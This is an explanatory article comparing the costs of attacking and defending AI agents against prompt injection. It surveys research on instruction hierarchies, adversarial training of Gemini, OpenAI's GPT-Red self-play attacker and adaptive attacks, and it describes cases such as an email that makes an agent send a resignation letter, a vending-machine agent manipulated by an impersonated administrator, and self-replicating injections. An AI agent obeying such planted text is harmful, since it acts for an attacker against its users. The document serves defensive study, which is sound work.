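# Prompt injection defence for AI agents and how its costs compare with the costs of attack

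## What prompt injection is and how the costs of attack and defence are counted

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser, an email account or a code terminal, to carry out a task for a user. In doing so, it reads a lot of text that the user didn't write. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone with no authority over the agent plants instructions in that text. If the agent follows them, it is working for the attacker. The injection is "indirect" when the instructions arrive through a web page, an email, a file or the result of a tool. This form matters most for agents because it can harm users who have only asked for ordinary help.

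Nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, says the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved and that the company aims instead to keep raising the attacker's costs. The useful questions are then how much it costs to break an agent, how much it costs to protect one, and which cost grows faster as both sides spend more. Specialists disagree about the answers, partly because they count costs differently.

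### How an injection reaches an agent

OpenAI's post describes a simple case that the company found in its own testing. A user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent opens the inbox, where a message from the attacker contains instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The agent treats these as the user's instructions, sends the letter and never writes the out-of-office reply.

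The attacker needed only an email address and the right text. For the attack to work, the agent had to open the message, mistake part of it for an instruction, and have permission to send mail. A defence can intervene at any of those points.

A person can tell a stranger's letter from a note from the boss, but a language model can mistake a stranger's email for an order. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens (roughly, fragments of words) and computes a likely continuation of the whole. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with an older weakness of websites. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can fix that completely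 with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, and David C concludes that a full fix of the SQL kind may never come.

Developers try to mark the boundary by wrapping each piece of text in a label for its role (system instructions, user, tool output) and training the model to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether those labels register inside the model. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of the role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. Then they applied it to text whose style and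 label disagreed. In one model, style affected the score far more than the label did. Text written the way users write scored 99.7% "user" under the user label, and still 87.6% when they relabelled it as tool output.

Ye and colleagues also found that agents were more likely to leak data when this internal confusion was greater. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate rose from 2% where the classifier showed the least confusion to 70% where it showed the most. These measurements require access to a model's parameters, so they come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The closed models behind most commercial agents may differ in degree. Still, the result makes David C's point more precise. A trained model does distinguish instructions from data to some extent, but an attacker can imitate the features it uses to do so.

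### The name, and two distinctions

The phrase "prompt injection" appeared in a tweet in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison made it common that September. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) responded to examples in which a translation program built on OpenAI's GPT-3 obeyed the text it was supposed to translate instead of translating it. This happened because developers were joining their own instructions and the user's text into one string. Willison compared the problem to SQL injection and hoped for a similar remedy, with separate inputs for instructions and data. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architecture then in use.

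In those first examples the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks by someone other than the user. It showed that text on a web page or in an email could redirect Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. The paper compared a model processing retrieved text to a computer running code from an unknown source.

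Jailbreaking is a different threat, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling this prompt injection. In a prompt injection, as OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it, a third party misleads the model, and the user is normally the victim. The difference affects costs because a jailbreaker reads every reply and can try again at once, while someone who has sent a hostile email may never learn why it failed. Several of the most careful cost measurements come from jailbreaks, so applying them to agents requires taking this difference into account.

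Static attacks also need to be distinguished from adaptive ones. A static attack is a fixed text written before its author knew the defence, while an adaptive attack changes in response to how the defended system behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report published with its model Claude Opus 4.6, warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may handle familiar patterns but fail against new ones. Even among adaptive attacks, the success rate always depends on the attacker as well as the defence. The security company Gray Swan supplied an adaptive attacker for Anthropic's tests of computer use, and it never succeeded against the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, when that model reasoned at length. Anthropic then had Gray Swan supply a stronger one, which reached 78.6% of its goals against the same model within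 200 attempts.

### What each side pays

The defender's first cost is training. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on them, but someone has to find those attacks first. OpenAI uses automated red-teaming, in which one AI system searches for attacks on another so that the developer can fix them. OpenAI's attacker is a language model that learns by trial and reward, and it can test a draft attack on a simulated agent several times before settling on a final version. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it said that it exposes the model to injections in simulated web pages during training, rewards the model for refusing them, and employs people to probe the browser agent for weaknesses.

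The developer pays for each round of this training, and the cost is the same however many people use the model afterwards. OpenAI runs another round when its search finds a new class of attack.

Other costs recur with every call. Inference-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer, rises if the developer relies on longer reasoning to spot attacks. Filters add costs too. Anthropic, for example, scans all untrusted content with classifiers, programs that flag likely injections, before the model acts on it. These checks add expense or delay for users even when there is no attack. Filters are a system-level defence, meaning one built around the model rather than into its weights. Other system-level defences include permissions and keeping untrusted data away from the part of the system that decides what to do.

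Defences can also reduce utility, meaning how well the agent still completes ordinary tasks. OpenAI advises people to keep the agent logged out where they can, to read each confirmation request carefully, and to avoid broad orders such as dealing with a whole inbox. This advice is sensible, but following it gives up some of the convenience of using an agent. Anthropic has published rare figures on the trade-off between utility and security. Its updated browser filters raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic than the old ones, but the number of test scenarios in which an attack got through to Claude Opus 4.6 rose from one to three, out of 389. An increase of two is too small to prove much, but the number also rose by two for each of the two older models tested.

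The attacker pays to search for a text that works, then for each attempt, and for delivery. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, put the search on a common scale by counting arithmetic operations, including those of any helper model and of the judge that decides whether an attempt has worked. The data concern jailbreaks. Against a mid-sized open-weight model, Qwen2.5 7B, the average cost of reaching a 50% success rate varied widely with the kind of attack:

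| Kind of attack | Compute to reach 50% success (trillion operations) | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 23 | 94% |
| A second model rewrites the prompt | 39 | 97% |
| Gradient-based search | 400 | 73% |

The most expensive method performed worst. Using the most sophisticated technique in the literature to estimate the cost of breaking this model would overstate it by a factor of about 17.

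An attempt takes little compute but may expose the attacker. David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine the text, and that failed tool calls can alert a defender who keeps good logs. The effort of delivery varies widely. An email goes straight to the inbox, whereas a web page has to be one that the right agent will visit, and Greshake and colleagues mention that attackers might promote such pages in search results. They judged that prompt injection takes fewer resources, less technical skill and less knowledge of the model than earlier attacks on machine learning. They were judging the systems of 2023, most of which had little protection.

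### What a success rate measures

The usual score is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attack achieves its goal. These two measures can give very different results. Anthropic's browser test gave an adaptive attacker ten tries in each of 389 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning or filters, 5.06% of attempts succeeded, while at least one attempt succeeded in 16.20% of scenarios in the same run.

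The second figure is the success rate within k attempts, the share of scenarios that the attacker breaks at least once in k tries. Here k = 10. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) define this rate formally for jailbreaks in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Each case scores 1 if any attempt works and 0 otherwise, and the rate is the expected average over cases. They also show that one value of k is not enough, because the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower single-attempt success rate than another but had overtaken it by the fifteenth try.

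Even when the number of attempts allowed, k, is fixed, the success rate doesn't show how many attempts an attacker needed. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine two models, one that can be broken on the first attempt and another that takes ten. Attacks on both have a 100% success rate within ten attempts, though the second model takes ten times as many attempts to break.

### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.6

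In the computer-use test, the model operates a graphical interface, and Gray Swan's stronger attacker can make up to 200 attempts at each goal, refining its text as it goes. Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, with extended thinking (the model's longer reasoning mode) on and no additional safeguards.

If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of ten failures in a row would be 0.822 to the tenth power, or about 14%. Ten attempts would therefore succeed at least once about 86% of the time, and 200 would almost certainly succeed. The real attacker had 200 attempts and could learn from its failures, but its success rate was still below 86%.

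The likely explanation is that 17.8% is an average over goals with very different chances of success. If ten hypothetical goals each had an 18% chance of being broken per attempt, ten attempts at each would break between eight and nine of them on average. If two had a 90% chance and the other eight had none, the average would still be 18%, but the attacker would soon break those two and never break the others. The real test lies between these extremes, with some goals broken almost immediately, others only after many attempts, and a few not at all. An attacker that got stuck on variations of one failing idea would produce a similar pattern, and the published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

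The test was small. The card does not give the number of goals, but all of the 200-attempt results are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were 14 goals and that 11 were broken. The larger browser test shows the same clustering, though. Ten independent attempts with a 5.06% success rate each would break about 40% of scenarios, but the observed share was 16.20%.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, a 2025 paper on repeated attempts, distinguishes what happens in a single case from the average over many cases. In a single case, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, because each new attempt multiplies it by the same fraction. The average shrinks much more slowly if enough cases have success chances close to zero. Feng and colleagues model the spread of those chances with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and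 1. They derive that the share of cases still unbroken after N attempts falls roughly in proportion to N to the power −α, where a small α means that many cases have success chances close to zero.

Fitting a curve of this type to the two Claude figures gives an α of about 0.3. On that curve, ten attempts break about half the goals, well short of 86%, and each further halving of the unbroken share takes roughly ten times as many attempts. This only illustrates how steeply the number of attempts needed can rise, because two points cannot test a curve with two free parameters and the formula assumes that attempts are independent.

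The cost of breaking the model therefore depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who will take any victim can pick the easy cases and make only an attempt or two, while one who needs a particular result may make 200 attempts and get nothing. The measured effect of a defence also depends on the number of attempts. Anthropic's filters cut the success rate of a single attempt nearly in half, from 17.8% to 9.7%, but cut the success rate within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

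Anthropic adds that real rates would probably be lower, because the attacker was strong and tuned against Claude, the scenarios were simplified, and the agent could always find the planted text. The attacker therefore needed no effort to get the text to the agent in this test. Success rates also depend on the setting. Attacks on the same model in coding had a 0% success rate within 200 attempts, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports 0% across 129 browser scenarios for a later Claude model.

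### The cost slope

A success rate compares one attacker with one defence at fixed budgets. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) examines which side gains as both budgets grow. It plots the attack compute needed for a fixed success rate (2% in its leading example) against the compute used for adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The steepness of the resulting line is the cost slope. Attack compute equals a constant times training compute raised to the power of this slope.

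At a slope of 1, both sides can double their spending and the success rate stays where it was. Below 1 the attacker has the advantage, and above 1 the defender does. The numbers in this table are invented, in arbitrary units:

| Defence compute | Attack compute needed, slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | Slope 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 160 | 640 |

At a slope of 0.5, quadrupling the defender's compute only doubles the compute an attacker needs. Raising the attacker's compute tenfold would take a hundred times as much defence compute. The slopes that Howe and colleagues measured were below 1, in models much smaller than today's best.

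The slope gives no information about the starting level of the attack cost, so a slope below 1 does not mean that defence is hopeless. If the attack cost in the first row of the table were ten million units, a slow rise from there would make little difference to most attackers.

The two axes also measure different things. Howe and colleagues count attack compute for each example attacked, but training compute for the whole model, so dividing one by the other can mislead. Suppose a developer spends $5 million on adversarial training, the model then handles 500 million tasks, and an attacker spends $50 to break one agent. The developer has spent 100,000 times as much as the attacker in total, but only one cent per task. Neither comparison is enough to show which side has the advantage, because the developer has to protect every task, including the many that nobody would ever attack, while the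 attacker pays only for chosen targets.

It makes more sense to compare the developer's spending with the total harm that the training prevents, and the attacker's spending with what a successful attack brings in. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the older security notion of a work factor, the effort needed to break a system, and argue that a weakness matters in practice only when exploiting it costs less than it is worth. Dividing the defence budget by a fixed number of tasks shifts the line sideways on a logarithmic plot but does not change its slope. The slope compares rates of growth and cannot show whose total bill is larger.

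Attackers can also spread their costs over many targets. Anthropic notes that a single hostile text on a public page could compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker targeting anyone in particular. Some attacks do work on several models, and Gray Swan picked such attacks for its tests of tool use. If the text that cost $50 to find worked on 10,000 agents, the attacker would have paid half a cent per agent, less than the developer's cent.

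## The view that training can keep models ahead of attackers

Defence becomes cheaper relative to attack if one training run can block a whole class of attacks before anyone outside the company finds it. People with the most optimistic view of prompt injection hope for this, though they don't expect a complete fix. They argue that a developer can use compute to make models more resistant, more or less automatically, by having a strong model attack the next one during training, and that this can keep defences ahead of the attacks outsiders discover. OpenAI has pursued the idea furthest. Researchers at Google DeepMind hold a weaker version, in which training is one necessary layer of defence among several.

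### Teaching a model whose instructions count

Training a model to resist injections requires a rule for which instructions it should follow. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Eric Wallace and five co-authors, proposed ranking the sources of text and training the model to defer to the higher-ranked source when two instructions conflict. The paper compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, because those models gave a stranger's text as much power as the developer's.

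The original method used artificial conflicts between instructions to teach GPT-3.5 three levels of authority, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). The model also had to keep following lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with the higher ones, according to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026). A model that ignored all lower-ranked instructions would be useless, because users' requests rank below the developer's instructions.

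*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI paper, gives several reasons why it is hard to train models to follow the instruction hierarchy. A model may break the hierarchy only because it misunderstood an instruction, conflicts can be subtle, and a model can learn to refuse too much. The paper's dataset uses tasks whose answers a program can check, and an attacker generates new examples during training. Training this way raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model became more helpful on general safety tests.

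### Google's hardening of Gemini 2.5

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind applied adversarial training to a commercial model. The researchers used automated attacks on Gemini 2.0 to generate thousands of successful injections, and paired each with a good response. To get these responses, they ran the model again with a warning added to its input and kept only the answers in which it ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these pairs and added reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

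They then attacked the new model from scratch. The attacker had to find a single text that would make the agent leak a user's passport number in many conversations the attacker had never seen. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The success rates below are shares of test conversations, and the query counts are the number of queries the attacker needed to find its best text.

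| Tool and kind of attack | Success, Gemini 2.0 | Success, Gemini 2.5 | Queries, 2.0 | Queries, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, tree search in plain language | 99.8% | 53.6% | 2,700 | 2,160 |
| Email, writer and critic models | 66.2% | 40.8% | 540 | 1,560 |
| Email, random-token search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 12,519 | 12,519 |
| Calendar, tree search in plain language | 100% | 94.6% | 4,320 | 2,160 |
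| Calendar, writer and critic models | 96.8% | 59.6% | 16,740 | 12,480 |
| Calendar, random-token search | 98.6% | 0% | 125,188 | none succeeded |

The six success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points. Training nearly eliminated the random-token attacks but did much less against attacks in plain language, the best of which still worked in nearly every calendar conversation. The query counts are less encouraging, because only one of the attacks that still worked on Gemini 2.5 took a longer search than before. In that case, the writer and critic models needed nearly three times as many queries in the email test. Tree search found its best text in fewer queries against the hardened model than against the old one, although that text also worked less often. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at under $10.

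The Gemini work still gives this view some support. Earlier academic studies had often found that adversarial training made models slightly worse at ordinary tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public ranking at its launch. Shi and colleagues also found that Gemini's security had not improved in step with its general abilities. Models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack, so developers had to work on resistance deliberately.

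The researchers themselves call adversarial training necessary but insufficient. Adding a warning after the untrusted text cut the attack's success rate against the trained model from 94.6% to 6.2%. That low rate is mostly due to the warning, which had held the same kind of attack to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 without adversarial training.

### How GPT-Red trains

Google's attack programs could search for longer, but they didn't improve with practice. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attacker that does. OpenAI used self-play to train GPT-Red, a language model, to break other language models. In self-play, an attacker and a group of defenders practise against each other, so as either side improves, the other gets harder material to learn from.

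Each round gives one defender from the group an ordinary agent task, such as researching a question on the web. The training system pauses the defender before it reads something an outsider could have written, such as a search result or an email body. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting private data sent elsewhere. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. When GPT-Red submits a final version, the system discards the trial runs, checks that the attack is within the rules, inserts it and lets the defender continue. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both models.

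GPT-Red earns a reward only if its attack is valid and achieves the goal. Rewriting the whole search tool, for example, is invalid because someone who controls one web page couldn't do that. The defender earns its reward by ignoring the injected instructions and completing the user's original task. If it were rewarded for resisting alone, the easiest way to win would be to refuse anything unusual or ignore all outside text, and nobody would want an agent that did that. Because the defender has to be able to complete its task, the attacker is restricted too. When GPT-Red replaces an image in a document, for example, it has to leave intact the facts that the defender needs.

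GPT-Red has more information than most real attackers would. It usually receives the user's latest message and the text it is about to replace. It can query the defender a limited number of times, and it sometimes receives the defender's whole run, often with the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. But it can alter only one tool result or a small set of unprivileged files.

The number of defenders also matters. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a few tricks. A varied group forced it to look for each model's particular weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues found that attacks developed against one of nine defenders did not always work on the other eight.

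OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, with about as much compute as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 products. The paper calls this the largest documented safety training run, but gives no figure in dollars or operations. OpenAI finished GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for the training of GPT-5.6, the model it was preparing for release. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red had already helped train earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2.

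The paper's graphs of how robustness changed during training come from smaller experiments on what OpenAI calls direct prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, for instance by getting a chatbot to reveal a secret PIN. This is closer to jailbreaking than to an attack through a hostile email, which OpenAI classes as indirect. Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5 model against different attackers and tested it on attacks kept out of its training. Its resistance rose almost steadily during self-play. It rose faster and ended higher than when the model trained against an attacker that didn't learn, even one that could test and revise its drafts.

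Attackers also gained from compute. Their success rate rose with the number of queries, and revising one attack repeatedly worked better than using the same number of queries on separate attempts. Both sides can therefore improve by using more compute, but these curves do not show how the cost of defence rises with the cost of attack. OpenAI trained a series of increasingly strong attackers and tested GPT-Red on a series of models, so it probably has most of the data needed to estimate this, but it has not published the compute used for each step.

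### What GPT-Red broke, and what GPT-5.6 resists

GPT-Red is a strong attacker. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports a test on a replica of a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

Not all of that gap comes from the special training. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender, and much better when it could test its drafts. OpenAI doesn't report hours or costs for either side, so the result shows what GPT-Red can find but not how cheaply. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

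GPT-Red also compromised a system outside the laboratory, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent by posing as an administrator. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and cancelled another customer's order.

The claim that training can keep up depends on OpenAI's results for Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, so the model mistakes the attacker's conclusions for its own. OpenAI reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On the company's hardest benchmark of direct injections, Sol failed a sixth as often as the best production model of four months earlier,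 which the announcement does not name. In environments kept out of training, 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded.

That last number, which has attracted the most attention, is weak evidence about agents that read other people's text. On the replica of the competition, where the injections are indirect, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was just under 4%, possibly 80 times the direct rate. That rate is an average over attempts, so the share of scenarios broken within several tries was probably higher. The test used the model without the further protections in OpenAI's products.

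OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a longer period, using a collection of known attacks. Its scores are the share of cases in which the model resisted. Connectors link the model to services such as email and calendars. The search and function-calling set contains stronger attacks of a similar form.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 64.9% | 42.3% |
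| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

The connector test no longer distinguishes between recent models. On the harder set, which still does, the failure rate fell from 57.7% to 9.0% over the series. Terra, a cheaper version of GPT-5.6, scored 94.6%, slightly better than Sol, so the protection isn't limited to the most expensive model.

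OpenAI says that the training left all normal capabilities unaffected and that the company checked for excessive refusals with purpose-built tests. It publishes no figures for this. The claim is plausible because the defenders had to finish their tasks to earn a reward, and Google reported something similar for Gemini. But a small loss of utility, repeated over hundreds of millions of tasks, could be one of the largest costs of the defence, and outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether there was any loss.

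### Why the developer might stay ahead

The argument for a lasting advantage is that OpenAI can practise attacks earlier than outsiders and under better conditions. It can run GPT-Red against an unreleased model in private, with detailed feedback and no risk of detection. An outsider has to wait for the release, learns less from each attempt, and may reveal the attack to defenders. If GPT-Red finds an attack first, the released model has already been trained against it. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys, so that it can use GPT-Red's skill to train them without making that skill available to attackers. OpenAI made a simpler version of this argument in December 2025, when it described finding and patching weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals could use them.

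The developer can also spread the cost over all its users. OpenAI's jailbreak testing is a separate effort, but it gives an idea of the amounts involved. OpenAI says it spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on automated searches for jailbreaks that work across many requests. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, 700,000 hours would cost $1.4 million, or 1.4 cents for each of 100 million users. A company protecting only its own agent could hardly afford such a search, but it gets the benefit when it uses the developer's model.

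Attackers' existing injections become less effective as new models are released. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against other GPT-5 models, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier models as on later ones. An attacker with a stock of working injections may have to replace some of them after every release.

The most ambitious claim in the argument is that the process is self-reinforcing. A better general model is a better starting point for the next attacker, whose attacks make the next model more robust, and that model is then a harder target to train against. Wallace and colleagues call this a flywheel. If it works, the investment that improves the products will also improve their defences, and an outside attacker would have to match much of that investment to keep up.

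### Testing a model with the attacker that trained it

GPT-5.6's best scores come from tests against the same attacker that generated its training data. A model can learn to resist one attacker and still be weak against another, so OpenAI kept several kinds of material out of training to check for this.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | What was new to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
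| Attacks and tasks kept out of training | GPT-Red | Stronger attacks, new datasets, and the whole field of agentic coding | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Replica of the 2025 competition | GPT-Red, revising as it went | Scenarios and goals | Just under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Recorded attacks from the competition | People | Scenarios and authors | None succeeded |

The tests in the first row are demanding. Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also left agentic coding out of the training, so the resistance measured there must have carried over from other kinds of work. Some of the remaining failures may be scoring errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect score. Even so, the results show that GPT-5.6 did more than memorise the attacks it had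 seen.

These tests don't show how GPT-5.6 would fare against an attacker trained to beat it. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5, then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could revise its drafts against GPT-5.6 during the tests, so the tests were adaptive, but OpenAI reports no further training of GPT-Red against the new model. The 0.05% figure therefore describes GPT-5.6 after it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but before GPT-Red had trained against it. The paper's experiments suggest that this further training would matter, because attackers from later in self-play were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender.

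Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 seemed unbreakable until Gray Swan supplied a stronger attacker, which shows how large the difference can be. A more informative test would be to resume GPT-Red's training against GPT-5.6 and report how much compute it needs to bring its success rate back to, say, 50% of scenarios. If each new model took several times as much compute to break as the last, while the defence budget grew by a smaller factor, that would provide the missing evidence that training can keep models ahead of attackers.

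The perfect score on human attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because people wrote those attacks for other models and nobody revised them after GPT-5.6 resisted. When Shi and colleagues replayed attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 on Gemini 2.5, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%, and they write that they would have overestimated the new model's security had they stopped there. New attacks produced the 94.6% in the calendar test.

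It is also unclear how much of a lead a private attacker model provides. Ye and colleagues, whose work on role confusion came out in March 2026, independently discovered the attack that imitates a model's reasoning. Their work appeared four months before GPT-5.6 was released, although earlier models may have had some protection from GPT-Red's predecessors. Ordinary models are capable attackers too. Wallace and colleagues set GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red succeeded in harder ones. GPT-Red's advantage seems to be in difficult attacks, and many criminals would be content with easy ones.

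It is also hard to say how much of the improvement since GPT-5.1 is due to GPT-Red, because the models differ in many other ways. Jailbreaks offer a rough comparison, because GPT-Red has had less training in them and in attacks spread over several messages. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol resists jailbreaks of that kind about as well as GPT-5.5 does. If the model's judgement had improved generally, it should have resisted these better too. The lack of improvement there suggests that the targeted training made the difference for injections, but also that the gains don't extend far beyond the kinds of attack GPT-Red was trained in.

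Sharing the cost of a defence also has a drawback, because any remaining weakness affects everyone who uses it. Shi and colleagues therefore designed their tests to find single texts that work as attacks in many contexts.

### The GPT-6 models

OpenAI's later models continue the pattern of near-perfect scores on direct injection and weaker ones on indirect injection. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the German IT company ctsd reports that the model, released in September 2026, blocks 99.99% of direct injections but fails in 8.5% of indirect scenarios, compared with 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The company doesn't identify the test, so readers can't tell from the 8.5% whether Astra is better or worse than GPT-5.6.

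GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, according to figures that OpenAI published on October 7 and Cross (2026) relays in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The failure rate is therefore nearly 300 times higher for indirect injections, the attacks that matter most to agents. OpenAI has since released a newer generation, which its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers.

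On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its private attacker, had discovered self-replicating injections in simulated environments (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). The agents copied the hostile text into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it, much as a computer worm spreads. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models against the threat. The finding supports the optimistic view, because a private attacker is supposed to reveal dangers to the developer before they harm anyone. But self-replicating injections would also be very cheap to deliver, since the attacker would pay only to reach the first agent and the victims' agents would spread the text from there.

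## The view that attackers keep the cost advantage

OpenAI's plan for GPT-Red depends on finding attacks before outsiders do. Those who think attackers keep the cost advantage point out that outsiders can wait until a developer has settled on a defence and released it, then study the product for as long as it stays in use. An attacker also needs only one success, can use it many times, and gets better tools from the same progress in AI that improves the defence. Security researchers have mostly argued for these points in separate papers, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

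### Why attack might stay cheaper

Researchers who test a defence usually assume that the attacker knows how it works. The assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay safe even when the enemy has the design. The assumption is fairly realistic for AI agents, because anyone can buy access to a commercial model and practise attacks on their own account. An attacker may test 200 drafts of an email before sending one to the victim.

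*PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on defending agents through training, points out that "adaptive" has two meanings in this field. Machine-learning researchers use it for an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers use it for one who keeps refining an attack by trying it on the target. Someone with an account and the defence's published description can be adaptive in both senses.

The attacker's second advantage is needing only one injection that works, whereas the developer has to block every kind of injection in every kind of document. This difference also affects training costs. Some of the strongest attacks use one language model to rewrite an injection and another to judge how close it came to succeeding. According to *PIPETTE*, that search is too expensive to produce the thousands of examples a training set needs. An attacker who wants a single injection can afford it, but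 the developer has to find a cheaper source of examples, such as an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning.

Attackers can spread the cost of finding an attack over many victims by reusing it. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that 15% to 50% of the attacks in a large public contest also worked on other models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) measured how long it takes to find a reusable attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated workplaces where agents handle email, banking, travel and team chat. Searching for an injection tailored to one task took about 0.6 hours on average, and searching for wording that would work across tasks took about four times as long, 2.4 hours. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the reusable attacks worked about as well as the tailored ones, succeeding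 in 45.2% of trials compared with 44.6%.

GPT-5 was much harder to attack in this way. Reusable attacks succeeded in only 4.7% of trials, and none succeeded in the travel setting, which the researchers had left out of the search. Fewer than 2% of the injections that a gradient-based search had developed on Qwen3-4B worked on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who wants to break a leading model probably has to develop attacks on that model or a closely related one.

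The last reason is that more capable AI models write more effective attacks. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the model writing the attacks, success against GPT-5 rose from 2.8% to 4.5% for tailored injections and from 0.4% to 4.7% for reusable ones. The gain was larger for reusable injections, whose cost is easiest to spread over many uses. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write attacks, and sometimes included an explicit warning to the target not to trust the injection.

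None of this guarantees that attack takes fewer resources than defence. Moving second helps attackers only if they have the resources to break the defence. The designs of modern ciphers are public and attackers have had decades to study them, but breaking them would still take more computation than anyone has.

### Twelve defences and their attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, using attackers who could adapt to each defence. The research group included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

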